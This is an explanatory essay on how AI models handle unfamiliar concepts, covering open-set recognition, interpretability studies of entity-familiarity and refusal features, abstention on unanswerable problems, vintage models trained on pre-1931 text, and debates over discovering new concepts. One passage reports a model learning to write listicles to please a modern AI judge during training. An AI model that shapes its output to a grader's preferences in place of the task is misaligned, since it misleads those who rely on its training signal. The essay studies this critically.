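All these tests measure what a model can do from memory. Consumer chatbots now often search the web before they answer, and Jung and Gonen noticed that searching frequently leads them to abstain when asked about invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents made its accuracy depend much less on how common a fact was in the training data.

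Search helps less with rare things that do exist. It may return only a page or two on an obscure term, and the model has little background knowledge for interpreting them. In languages with few web pages, an empty result is weak evidence that a thing doesn't exist, so a model that relies on search may deny the existence of things its users know well. Some hospitals and security agencies can't let a model send queries to the open web, and a made-up answer could do more harm there than in most places.

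A model also has to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gave the example of "MCP", which in a question about AI usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software. If the model expands the abbreviation wrongly, it may find plenty of accurate pages about something else, silently substitute that topic for the one the user asked about, and cite those pages as sources.

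## Can a model tell that it has met something unfamiliar?

A model that silently replaces one topic with another won't search, ask for clarification or decline to answer unless something detects that the input is unfamiliar. The output format of many AI systems makes this harder to detect.

Take a classifier that sorts microscope images of plankton into copepods, diatoms and radiolarians. It computes a score *z* for each label, and a formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

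*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃))

Here exp(*z*) is 2.718 raised to the power *z*. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These add up to 1, so no probability is left for "none of these". If the image shows a jellyfish larva, the classifier still divides all its probability among three wrong labels, and someone who sees only the top label reads "copepod".

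Security systems that identify radio transmitters by small quirks in their signals have the same problem. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) points out that such a classifier assigns an intruder's device to whichever authorised device it most resembles, and so lets the attacker in. This substitution is unavoidable because the classifier's list of labels contains only authorised devices.

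### Scoring novelty

*Open-set recognition* is the task of classifying inputs from known categories while rejecting inputs from categories that were not in training. *Out-of-distribution detection* is broader and covers any input unlike the training data, such as a familiar species photographed with a new kind of microscope. The model usually gives probabilities for the known categories and a separate score for whether the input belongs to any of them. *SmoothOperator* (2026) states this set-up formally.

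The simplest score is the highest probability. If it falls below a threshold, say 0.7, the system answers "unknown". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that this relies on unfamiliar inputs getting low probabilities, which they often don't. The softmax formula shows two reasons:

| Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
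| 6, 3, 0 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 |

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so an image that matches all three labels very badly (−8, −9, −10) gets the same probabilities as one that matches them fairly well with the same gaps between scores. The highest raw score would distinguish the two images. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) cites earlier work on images, which found that raw scores were better than probabilities for rejecting unknowns.

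Raw scores can't fix the last row, though. A classifier typically computes its scores as weighted sums of features. If we ignore any constant terms, tripling every feature triples every score, so 2, 1, 0 becomes 6, 3, 0. A strange image that activates the features strongly can therefore score higher as a copepod than most real copepods do, by either measure.

To add a fourth label for "none of these", the developers would need training examples of everything else that might turn up under the microscope. A method called OpenMax avoids this by computing the score for the extra label from how far the network's activity is from what is typical of each known category. Researchers have used similar methods on text, for example by treating some news topics as known and holding back the others (*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) gives a short history).

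A model can also choose a "none of these" option for inputs that do have an answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding "Unknown" to the permitted answers made language models choose it for questions they could otherwise answer. The correct answer could still be read from the middle layers, but the later layers overrode it.

Studies have fairly consistently found that classifiers that are better at telling known categories apart are also better at rejecting unknown ones. The action-recognition benchmark showed this for videos, and *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) cites the same result for other images. This is likely because both tasks use the same learned features. However, a successful rejection yields only the label "unknown". *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (2026) notes that open-set methods generally don't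 go on to form the new category.

### Features for known and unknown names

A language model also ends in a softmax, but its labels are tokens, so it can write "I don't know" instead of guessing. To do this reliably, something inside the model would have to trigger that reply at the right time.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a trigger in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. For each feature, they calculated

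separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

and did the reverse to find features for known names. To avoid a feature that worked only for films, say, they compared each feature's *lowest* score across the four types and picked the highest. A feature that scored 0.6 on all four would beat one that scored 0.9 on three and 0.2 on the last.

The selected "unknown" feature was active on the made-up names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", the last presented as a Beatles song. A "known" feature was active on the real versions. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown feature was active more often on these and the known feature less often, so the features don't respond only to misspellings and odd titles.

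They then changed the features' activity while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown feature made the model decline almost every question, and removing it from the weights made the model refuse much less often. Turning up the known feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1-8B.

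Part of the mechanism seems to involve attention. In later layers, certain attention steps fetch facts from the last token of a name. Turning up the unknown feature makes these steps attend to that token less, so the model retrieves fewer facts about the name.

The interventions were about twice the size of the layer's normal activity, so they show effects the features can have, but not necessarily the ones they usually have. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines these two features to distinguish their possible effects from their usual ones.

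### Refusal as the default

Training a model only to predict text gives it no incentive to avoid guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model's output was an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a record of such a person.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Names appear to activate "unknown name" features by default too, which strengthens the refusal. If the name is Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and the model says "Basketball". On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing in the question is familiar enough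 to switch the refusal off, so it doesn't have to detect that the name is unfamiliar.

Lindsey and colleagues checked this by turning up the "known" features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned down the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism can produce an invented answer without any interference. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that other people wrote. The steps seem to be:

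1. Karpathy's name activates some of the features for known people and known answers, though less strongly than Jordan's does.
2. These features suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.
3. The model starts an answer and needs a title. It has no title that it reliably connects with Karpathy, but it does connect Karpathy with deep learning.
4. It produces "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the best-known titles in that field.

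The model had recognised the person, which is different from knowing the fact. It declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who did the tracing, whose name was less familiar to it. It also declined to answer the question about Karpathy once the researchers had turned the "known" features down far enough.

This account is incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan, and the other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The tracing method gives Anthropic's researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

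### Errors about familiar subjects

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how common errors like the Karpathy one are. They gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3-8B and blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's prediction a lot, the model had been relying on what it associated with the name. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together.

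By this measure, such associations caused 16% of the wrong answers. They caused about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and about 29% on the most popular, so they may matter more in everyday use than the overall figure suggests.

Methods that read the model's internal activity were good at detecting errors that were not based on associations, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5. For errors based on associations, the AUCs were only 0.48 to 0.69. Training the model to decline worked in 82% of cases involving errors not based on associations and 33% of cases involving errors that were.

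Some of this follows from the definitions. Cheang and colleagues classed an error as an association error if blocking the name affected it more than it affected the average correct answer, so these errors had to resemble correct answers in that way. But they also measured the strength of the activity on the name itself, which was about the same for correct answers and association errors and up to 5% weaker for the other errors.

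### Do the signals carry over?

Familiarity signals carry over well from one kind of name to another. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish language models on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each kind. Probes trained to separate famous from invented names of one kind had average AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on the other kinds.

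The probes also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly. They did worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones, scoring 0.82 to 0.91. This fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models respond similarly to rare and invented things.

The smallest of these models had a nearly perfect familiarity signal but was not consistently correct about any of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest was consistently correct about 19. The models also hardly ever acted on the signal. In 2,520 responses about athletes, most of whom were obscure or invented, they declined to answer twice.

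A follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covered four model families. All had a signal that separated real from invented names, but only Google's Gemma 4 declined to answer. The largest models tested from the other three families each gave 1,600 answers with no refusals. Gemma 4 12B declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% for cities, which looks more like a tendency to decline biographical questions than a response to missing knowledge.

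Pushing Gemma's activity along the familiarity direction towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate on famous athletes from 24% to 100%, and pushing it towards "familiar" lowered the rate on unfamiliar ones from 73% to 0%. Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes used in the test, so the effect may be somewhat smaller on new names. Models also seem to detect unfamiliar things along a different direction from the one that controls their response. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared the two directions in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and found them nearly at right angles, with cosines of 0.12 to 0.20.

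Probes may work less well on larger models. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes a probe that predicted whether a model knew a fact before the model had written anything. The probe's AUC was 0.953 for Llama 3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, and none of them is close in size to the leading models.

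Signals for other kinds of unanswerable question carry over less well. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained a probe to detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. It was right about 90% of the time on new passages and also did well on equations with an undefined variable, but it did badly at detecting whether the model knew a celebrity's age. The model's useful features for celebrities were different from the ones that worked for passages.

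Some apparent signals that a model has met something unfamiliar come from the wording of the question. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that on one popular test, a classifier that saw only the text of the questions did nearly as well as a probe inside the model. Wording doesn't explain the whole internal signal, though, because part of it carried over to ordinary factual questions about invented countries.

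Most of this work uses the names of particular people, places and works. It is much less clear whether the same features respond to unfamiliar concepts, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that their features may be specific to recalling facts. Technical terms are often built from familiar words, which might be enough to stop a model from refusing by default. Jung and Gonen tested both invented terms and invented names, though they looked only at the models' answers. Llama 3.3-70B explained 51% of the terms and 24% of the names, while Qwen 3-32B explained 14% of the terms and 24% of the names. Results on names are therefore a poor guide to what a model will do with concepts.

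### Reasoning models and an undefined symbol

One mathematics problem comes closer to testing a missing concept. The task is to calculate [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)], but the problem doesn't define the operation ⊗. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models problems like this and told them to write "I don't know" if information was missing. The models correctly abstained on 17% to 54% of the problems.

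In some failures, the model invented details, such as a delivery charge that was not in the problem. In others, it noted that the operation was undefined, tried another interpretation, and kept repeating this until it ran out of space. When the researchers interrupted these loops and asked for an answer, the models could correctly abstain in more than half of the cases.

The models' internal activity contained a similar signal. By the end of the reasoning, probes could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy in most of the models. Liu and colleagues used such a probe to decide when to interrupt the model and remind it that it could abstain. This raised the rate of correct abstention to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

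The method may be less useful for models that already abstain well. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on a newer Qwen model, where it made almost no difference (79.2% accuracy with the probe and 79.4% without). Further training that rewarded efficient reasoning raised accuracy to 83.4%.

### When nothing looks unfamiliar

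A system can easily spot an undefined symbol or a name that nobody has heard of. It is much harder for it to notice that a familiar description covers different things it doesn't distinguish.

Suppose biologists discover that the images labelled "copepod" show two species, which differ in the number of bristles on one leg. The plankton classifier learned from pictures of both under a single label, so representing the bristles would not have improved its accuracy in training. A new picture of either species gets a high score for "copepod". A novelty detector won't flag it, because the training set contains thousands of similar pictures.

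A stricter threshold wouldn't help either. Let **h**(*x*) be the classifier's internal activity for picture *x*, and let *S* be any novelty score computed from that activity. If two pictures produce the same activity, then

*S*(**h**(*x*₁)) = *S*(**h**(*x*₂)),

and every threshold either flags both or accepts both. Real networks rarely respond to two pictures in exactly the same way, so a trace of the bristles may survive. But someone would have to know about the bristles to train a probe for them.

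Language models face the same difficulty with ordinary words. Every word in "My brother called" is familiar, so a model with only the English concept of a brother has no signal that anything is missing. A model that has learned the Korean words for brothers can detect that the sentence doesn't say whether he is older or younger than the speaker. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls cases where a model is unaware of its own lack of knowledge "unknown unknowns", and says that open-set recognition covers them only partially.

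A missing distinction can show up as a pattern of errors. A system that treats two copepod species as one will predict badly where copepods occur if one species lives in warm water and the other in cold, and more pictures with the same label won't fix this. The system can discover the problem this way only if it makes predictions that depend on the distinction and then finds out whether they were right.

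## Can a model reach a concept that its training text never contained?

When predictions keep failing, people sometimes come up with a new concept that explains the errors, as physicists did in the early 1900s when they began to treat light as packets of energy. It's hard to test whether a language model could do the same, because a modern model's training text already contains almost any concept a researcher could ask it to find.

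*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that later knowledge still affects the answers of a model instructed to ignore everything after a certain date, especially when that knowledge is indirectly connected to the question. Some researchers have therefore trained *vintage language models*, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. If such a model comes up with a later idea, it can't have copied the idea, provided that its training data contained no later text.

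### A model from 1930

One of the largest vintage models is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court rulings. They also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

The twin did better on average, mainly on tests of knowledge, but the two were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic. About half of the overall gap disappeared when the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The other half can't come from missing modern concepts, because the remaining questions don't require them.

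The team also tested whether vintage models could write Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. Each prompt contained a few example programs, and each model had 100 tries at every problem. The vintage models did far worse than their modern twins, though larger ones did slightly better than smaller ones. The vintage models' correct programs were all either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

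In the best-known success, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. If the letters have the numbers 0 to 25, the program calculates

*y* = (*x* + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the alphabet starts again after "z". The letter "a" becomes "f", and "x" becomes "c". The task was to write the program that decodes the message. Talkie copied the example and changed the plus sign to a minus:

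*x* = (*y* − 5) mod 26.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That is plausible, but ciphers and subtraction were both familiar in 1930. The model lacked only the notation, which the prompt supplied. With 100 tries, a model that copies the example and occasionally changes a symbol might also find the answer by luck.

The team hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimated they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest vintage models.

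### What surprise at an event measures

A simple way to study what a vintage model lacks is to show it descriptions of later events and measure how improbable it finds the text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights that they trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia and calculated

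bits per byte = *L* ÷ (ln 2 × *n*).

Here *n* is the length of the description in bytes, and *L* is the sum of −ln *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts the result into bits. For a description of 100 bytes with *L* = 85.6, the result is 85.6 ÷ 69.3, or about 1.235. That was TypewriterLM's average for events before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues also measured other vintage models, including talkie, and a modern one:

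| Model | Text ends | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

The increases in surprise show that the cutoffs mostly kept later text out of training, but they are poor evidence of missing concepts. Llama's text ends in 2023, and almost nothing in the next two years requires a new concept, yet its surprise rose as much as talkie's. The comparison is rough because only 38 of the events came after Llama's cutoff.

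A description can also be surprising because of its date or the names in it. The scored text includes the year, so a model from 1913 will assign "1957" a low probability whatever happened then. TypewriterLM's average increase of 0.369 bits per byte comes to about 37 bits for a 100-byte description. Its vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so a token it can't predict at all adds about log₂ 32,000 = 15 bits. A single unfamiliar name of two or three tokens could account for most of the increase, even if the event was an ordinary election.

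Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. The events' surprisingness to Talkie rose most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. If missing concepts were the main cause, it should have kept rising as more events involved computers and the internet. A better test would add a short definition of the new thing to the prompt and measure how much less surprising the rest of the text becomes.

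### Recall and leaks

Luo and colleagues also asked the models whether they knew about each event and what year it happened. They used 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model could identify correctly. To count as strictly correct, an answer had to give the year and an accurate detail that wasn't in the question, while a looser standard required only the detail.

| Model | Before the cutoff, strict | Before, loose | After the cutoff, strict | After, loose |
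|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. These models recall few of the events that their text does cover, so more later events may have leaked than they answer correctly. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones (20.3%), its 0.6% rate on later events would mean that about 3% of them are somewhere in its training text (0.6 ÷ 20.3). The same calculation gives about 2% for talkie. The real figures could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in only a few documents, or lower, because some correct answers may be guesses.

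Luo and colleagues traced one leak to misdated library records. TypewriterLM correctly dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably because its training text included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The catalogue dated every volume to 1882, the year the series began. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in a congressional journal that started in 1789.

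Talkie has similar problems. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some New Deal laws. In their text, Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to an earlier version with 7 billion weights, but in a caption they attribute it to the final version. They also report that the final version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though they had filtered the documents by looking for phrases too modern for each document's supposed date.

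Even a small leak matters in a test of discovery, because a single document can contain the idea the model is supposed to find.

### Answers about later inventions

A vintage model still produces text when asked about something that didn't exist when its training text was written. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on texts from 1800 to 1875, then gave it three words for later inventions. It described an airplane as useless in open air, connected the internet with the sea, and responded to "computer" by describing an enlarged lung full of pus.

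Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret the last answer as an analogy built from Victorian ideas. They suggest that the model went from computers to calculation, then to statistics, then to birth and death records, and finally to diseased lungs. If that were right, the model would be doing something like the Chukchee speakers who called a screw a "rotating nail", but with a much worse result.

A simpler explanation is that the model is weak and drifted into a medical passage. A version of the same model recalled none of the events in Luo and colleagues' strict test. "Computer" is also an odd example of a missing concept, because in 1875 the word already meant a person who does calculations. A model with a good grasp of its training text could have given that meaning. To tell an analogy from drift, researchers could ask the model about a nonsense word and check whether the answers differ, or repeat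 the original question many times and see whether calculation and statistics keep coming up.

Stronger vintage models can also fail to mention things that appear in their training text. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM what "matches" means, it described the act of matching things and left out the matches people light, which were common long before 1913. An omission is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

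### Small models and bad scans

These failures make it hard to interpret what vintage models can't do. If talkie failed to come up with an idea from 1936, that might be because no language model can go beyond its training text, or because talkie is small and learned from poor data.

All text from before 1931 comes from paper, and the programs that turn scanned pages into text make many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" came out as "e^merald ^reen". Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary scans reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern scanning systems that use language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which would ruin the experiment. The team is building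 its own scanning system for old text.

There is also much less old text than modern text. Talkie needed 13 billion weights to match GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion, on a test of everyday common sense.

On one common-sense test, unfamiliar wording hurt models more than unfamiliar topics did. In the test, a model picks the most sensible ending for a short scene. When Luo and colleagues removed scenes that needed knowledge from after 1800, TypewriterLM's accuracy stayed at about 36%. They then had a modern model rewrite some of the remaining scenes in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

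A vintage model's failure to discover something is therefore weak evidence about language models in general, while a success would be much stronger evidence if researchers could rule out a leak into the training text. Before interpreting a failure, they could check whether the model can explain an equally difficult concept that its training text does contain.

Researchers can avoid bad scans and old-fashioned prose by removing a single subject from modern text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to make openly released models harder to misuse. They filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models on the rest. These models did badly on questions about the missing subject and about as well as unfiltered models on other topics. But they could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. They still knew enough general biology to understand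 it, so the filter had removed knowledge more than concepts.

### Rediscovering relativity and quantum theory

Following instructions in a prompt is much easier than coming up with the idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general procedure. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough without telling the system's developers in advance. The system then receives all the knowledge available before that breakthrough and nothing later, and has to make the discovery itself.

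The training cutoff determines what the test measures. General relativity began with Einstein's idea that acceleration is indistinguishable from gravity, which he had in 1907 while writing a review article and published in it. A complete record up to 1911 would therefore contain the idea. A cutoff of 1906 would test whether a model can find it, while a cutoff of 1911 would mostly test whether the model can turn it into a theory. Talkie can't be used for either test because its training text runs to 1930. TypewriterLM's ends in 1913, but it learned only from English sources, and Einstein published mainly in German.

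Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis has tried something similar with GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it was then trained further on physics texts and example answers. In the last stage, it was rewarded for its reasoning when explaining observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. One such observation was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, which makes sense if light comes in packets. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

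A score like this is hard to interpret, because rewards can leak information. Suppose the model writes eight explanations, and a grader who knows modern physics rewards the one closest to the truth. That choice gives the model up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about modern physics, without showing it any modern text. Over hundreds of training steps, this information could add up to a large part of the answer. Levine and colleagues saw a harmless case of this when they used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers during training. The 7-billion-weight version of talkie learned to write listicles, the list-style articles popular on the web.

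Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks by requiring every word in their example training answers to appear in the historical passage the answer came from, except for a short list of words like "the" and "this". This rule keeps out modern vocabulary, but a modern model still helped select the answers.

Machina Mirabilis also gives the model the observations that turned out to matter. Physicists at the time had to notice them among many other puzzling results, so the test covers only part of what they did.

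In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead give modern language models a known discovery disguised as a puzzle, without the field's technical terms. This avoids bad scans and small models, but the model has probably read the solution, so if it succeeds, it may have recognised the problem behind the unfamiliar description.

### Zahavy's argument about new axioms

In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity, even with everything Einstein knew. Zahavy divides reasoning into three kinds. *Deduction* works out what follows from given assumptions, *induction* finds patterns in many observations, and *abduction* proposes a new explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models are good at deduction and induction but can’t do the kind of abduction that produces new axioms,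 the basic assumptions of a theory.

The argument against induction is that the available data gave almost no reason to doubt Isaac Newton's theory of gravity. In that theory, a falling body accelerates at

*a* = (*m*ᵍ ÷ *m*ⁱ) × *g*,

where *m*ᵍ is the mass that gravity acts on, *m*ⁱ is the mass that resists being moved, and *g* is the strength of gravity. Nothing in the theory explains why the two masses should be equal, but experiments had shown that they were, to about one part in a billion. The only known problem was a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct.

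Deduction couldn't have produced general relativity either, since it needs axioms to start from. Einstein found the crucial axiom by imagining that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. A physicist in a box accelerating through empty space would see objects drop to the floor as if gravity were pulling them. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects, which explains why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Zahavy argues that this depended on imagining physical sensations, and that language models can't do this because they learn from text. He proposes giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift and watching what happens.

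Zahavy makes a good case that better predictions alone wouldn't have led to general relativity, but text could still contain the necessary clues. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass appeared in physics books as an unexplained coincidence, and a model could search the literature for such coincidences. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could also have noticed the conflict between Newton's theory and electromagnetism. That conflict was a large part of Einstein's motivation.

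The claim about sensations is weaker. Einstein reported thinking this way, but that doesn't show it was the only way to reach the idea. The thought experiment takes only a few sentences to describe, and readers who have never been in a falling lift can follow it. Zahavy supports the claim with one historical case and doesn't test any models. The argument from missing data also doesn't apply to quantum theory, because physicists had several experimental results that the old theories couldn't explain.

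General relativity also may not have required a concept that nobody could build from existing ones. The mathematics of curved space already existed, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann found it for him in 1912. By the definition used here, "curved spacetime" was then a gap that existing concepts could fill. The difficulty was finding the right combination among a vast number of useless ones, with little evidence to guide the search.

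### New concepts in mathematics

Zahavy thinks mathematics also needs such leaps, though they would involve abstract structures instead of falling bodies. That makes mathematics a good test of the argument, because a system can do it without any experience of the physical world.

In June 2026, Burtsev, He and colleagues wrote in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that AI was adding to human creativity in these fields, not displacing it. Their examples included checking proofs, searching for counterexamples and suggesting intermediate steps. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, which goes well beyond assistance.

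These proofs don't settle whether AI can form new concepts. A conjecture is a precise statement in existing mathematical terms, so a system can prove one without inventing the question. Zahavy already accepts that AI can be very good at deduction, and he contrasts proving a given conjecture with Einstein's work, which didn't start from one.

However, a proof may need concepts that the question doesn't mention. Mathematicians had long asked which equations can be solved with a formula like the one for quadratic equations. The question uses only ordinary algebra, but around 1830 Évariste Galois answered it with the new concept of a *group*, which describes the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions while preserving the relations between them. An AI proof could contain an equally new concept, but a proof-checking program wouldn't reveal it, because it checks only whether each step is valid.

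It is also hard to say what would count as a new concept. In formal mathematics, anyone can replace a defined term with its definition and the proof will still work, so a definition never makes it possible to express something new, much as Polish *pojutrze* expresses the same idea as "the day after tomorrow". But without definitions, a proof can quickly become too long to use. If each of 20 definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last one in full takes 2²⁰ copies of the starting term, or more than a million. A system without the intermediate definitions would have little chance of finding a proof that relies on them, even though it could express every step.

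Unlike a new definition, a new axiom adds an assumption that doesn't follow from the existing axioms. An AI system that proves theorems from the standard axioms of mathematics therefore can't refute Zahavy's claim about axioms. It could still show that AI can form useful new concepts. To check this, mathematicians could replace each newly defined term in an AI proof with its full definition and see how much longer the proof becomes. They would also need to check whether the definition helps with other problems, as the mathematical concept of a group later did in physics and chemistry.

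## Can a model be taught a new concept without retraining it?

Learning a concept from someone else is easier than inventing it, and people teach language models new terms every day. A company explains its jargon in a prompt, or a user pastes in a few sentences that contain a slang word. The model has to pick up the meaning from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A newer method adds one word to the model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding.

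Neither method changes the layers that process the text, so if the model can use the concept afterward, it's unclear whether the method taught it something new or only indicated which of its existing abilities to use.

### Definitions

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow definitions by giving them the rules of invented languages. The prompts included no examples of correct output, so the models had no pattern to copy. The models tested were GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3 (with and without step-by-step reasoning), all now old.

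One prompt contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English and an instruction to write a story in a language built from them. In a typical GPT-4o story, the listed pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs. When the prompt had the same list but an instruction to write an ordinary English story, the figure was 0.2%. The model was therefore following the instruction about how to use the pairs, not just repeating them because they were in the prompt.

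A harder task was to translate between two invented languages using about 15 rules at once. For example, the ending "-qw" meant the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so a model that copied the ending would change the meaning. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. Another version had about 17 rules and used digits and punctuation marks instead of letters. Zimmerman and colleagues scored each answer by how many short character sequences it shared with the correct one, with 1 being a perfect match. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo-2 and Llama-3.

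Both versions use familiar ideas such as tense, possession and kinship, and only the notation is new. The good results show that models can combine known concepts in an unfamiliar way, but not that they can learn a concept they couldn't already build. The strange notation and the number of rules, rather than a missing concept, may explain the bad results.

### Learning a word from sentences

People learn most words without a definition. After reading "Susie learned to dax last winter" and "People dax on tall mountains where there's lots of snow", most readers would guess that "dax" means "ski". Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, tested whether Llama-3 8B can do this. For each of four words, they gave the model four example sentences with the word replaced by "dax", then checked which set of examples made a fifth sentence most probable.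 The model matched the fifth sentence to the right word 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

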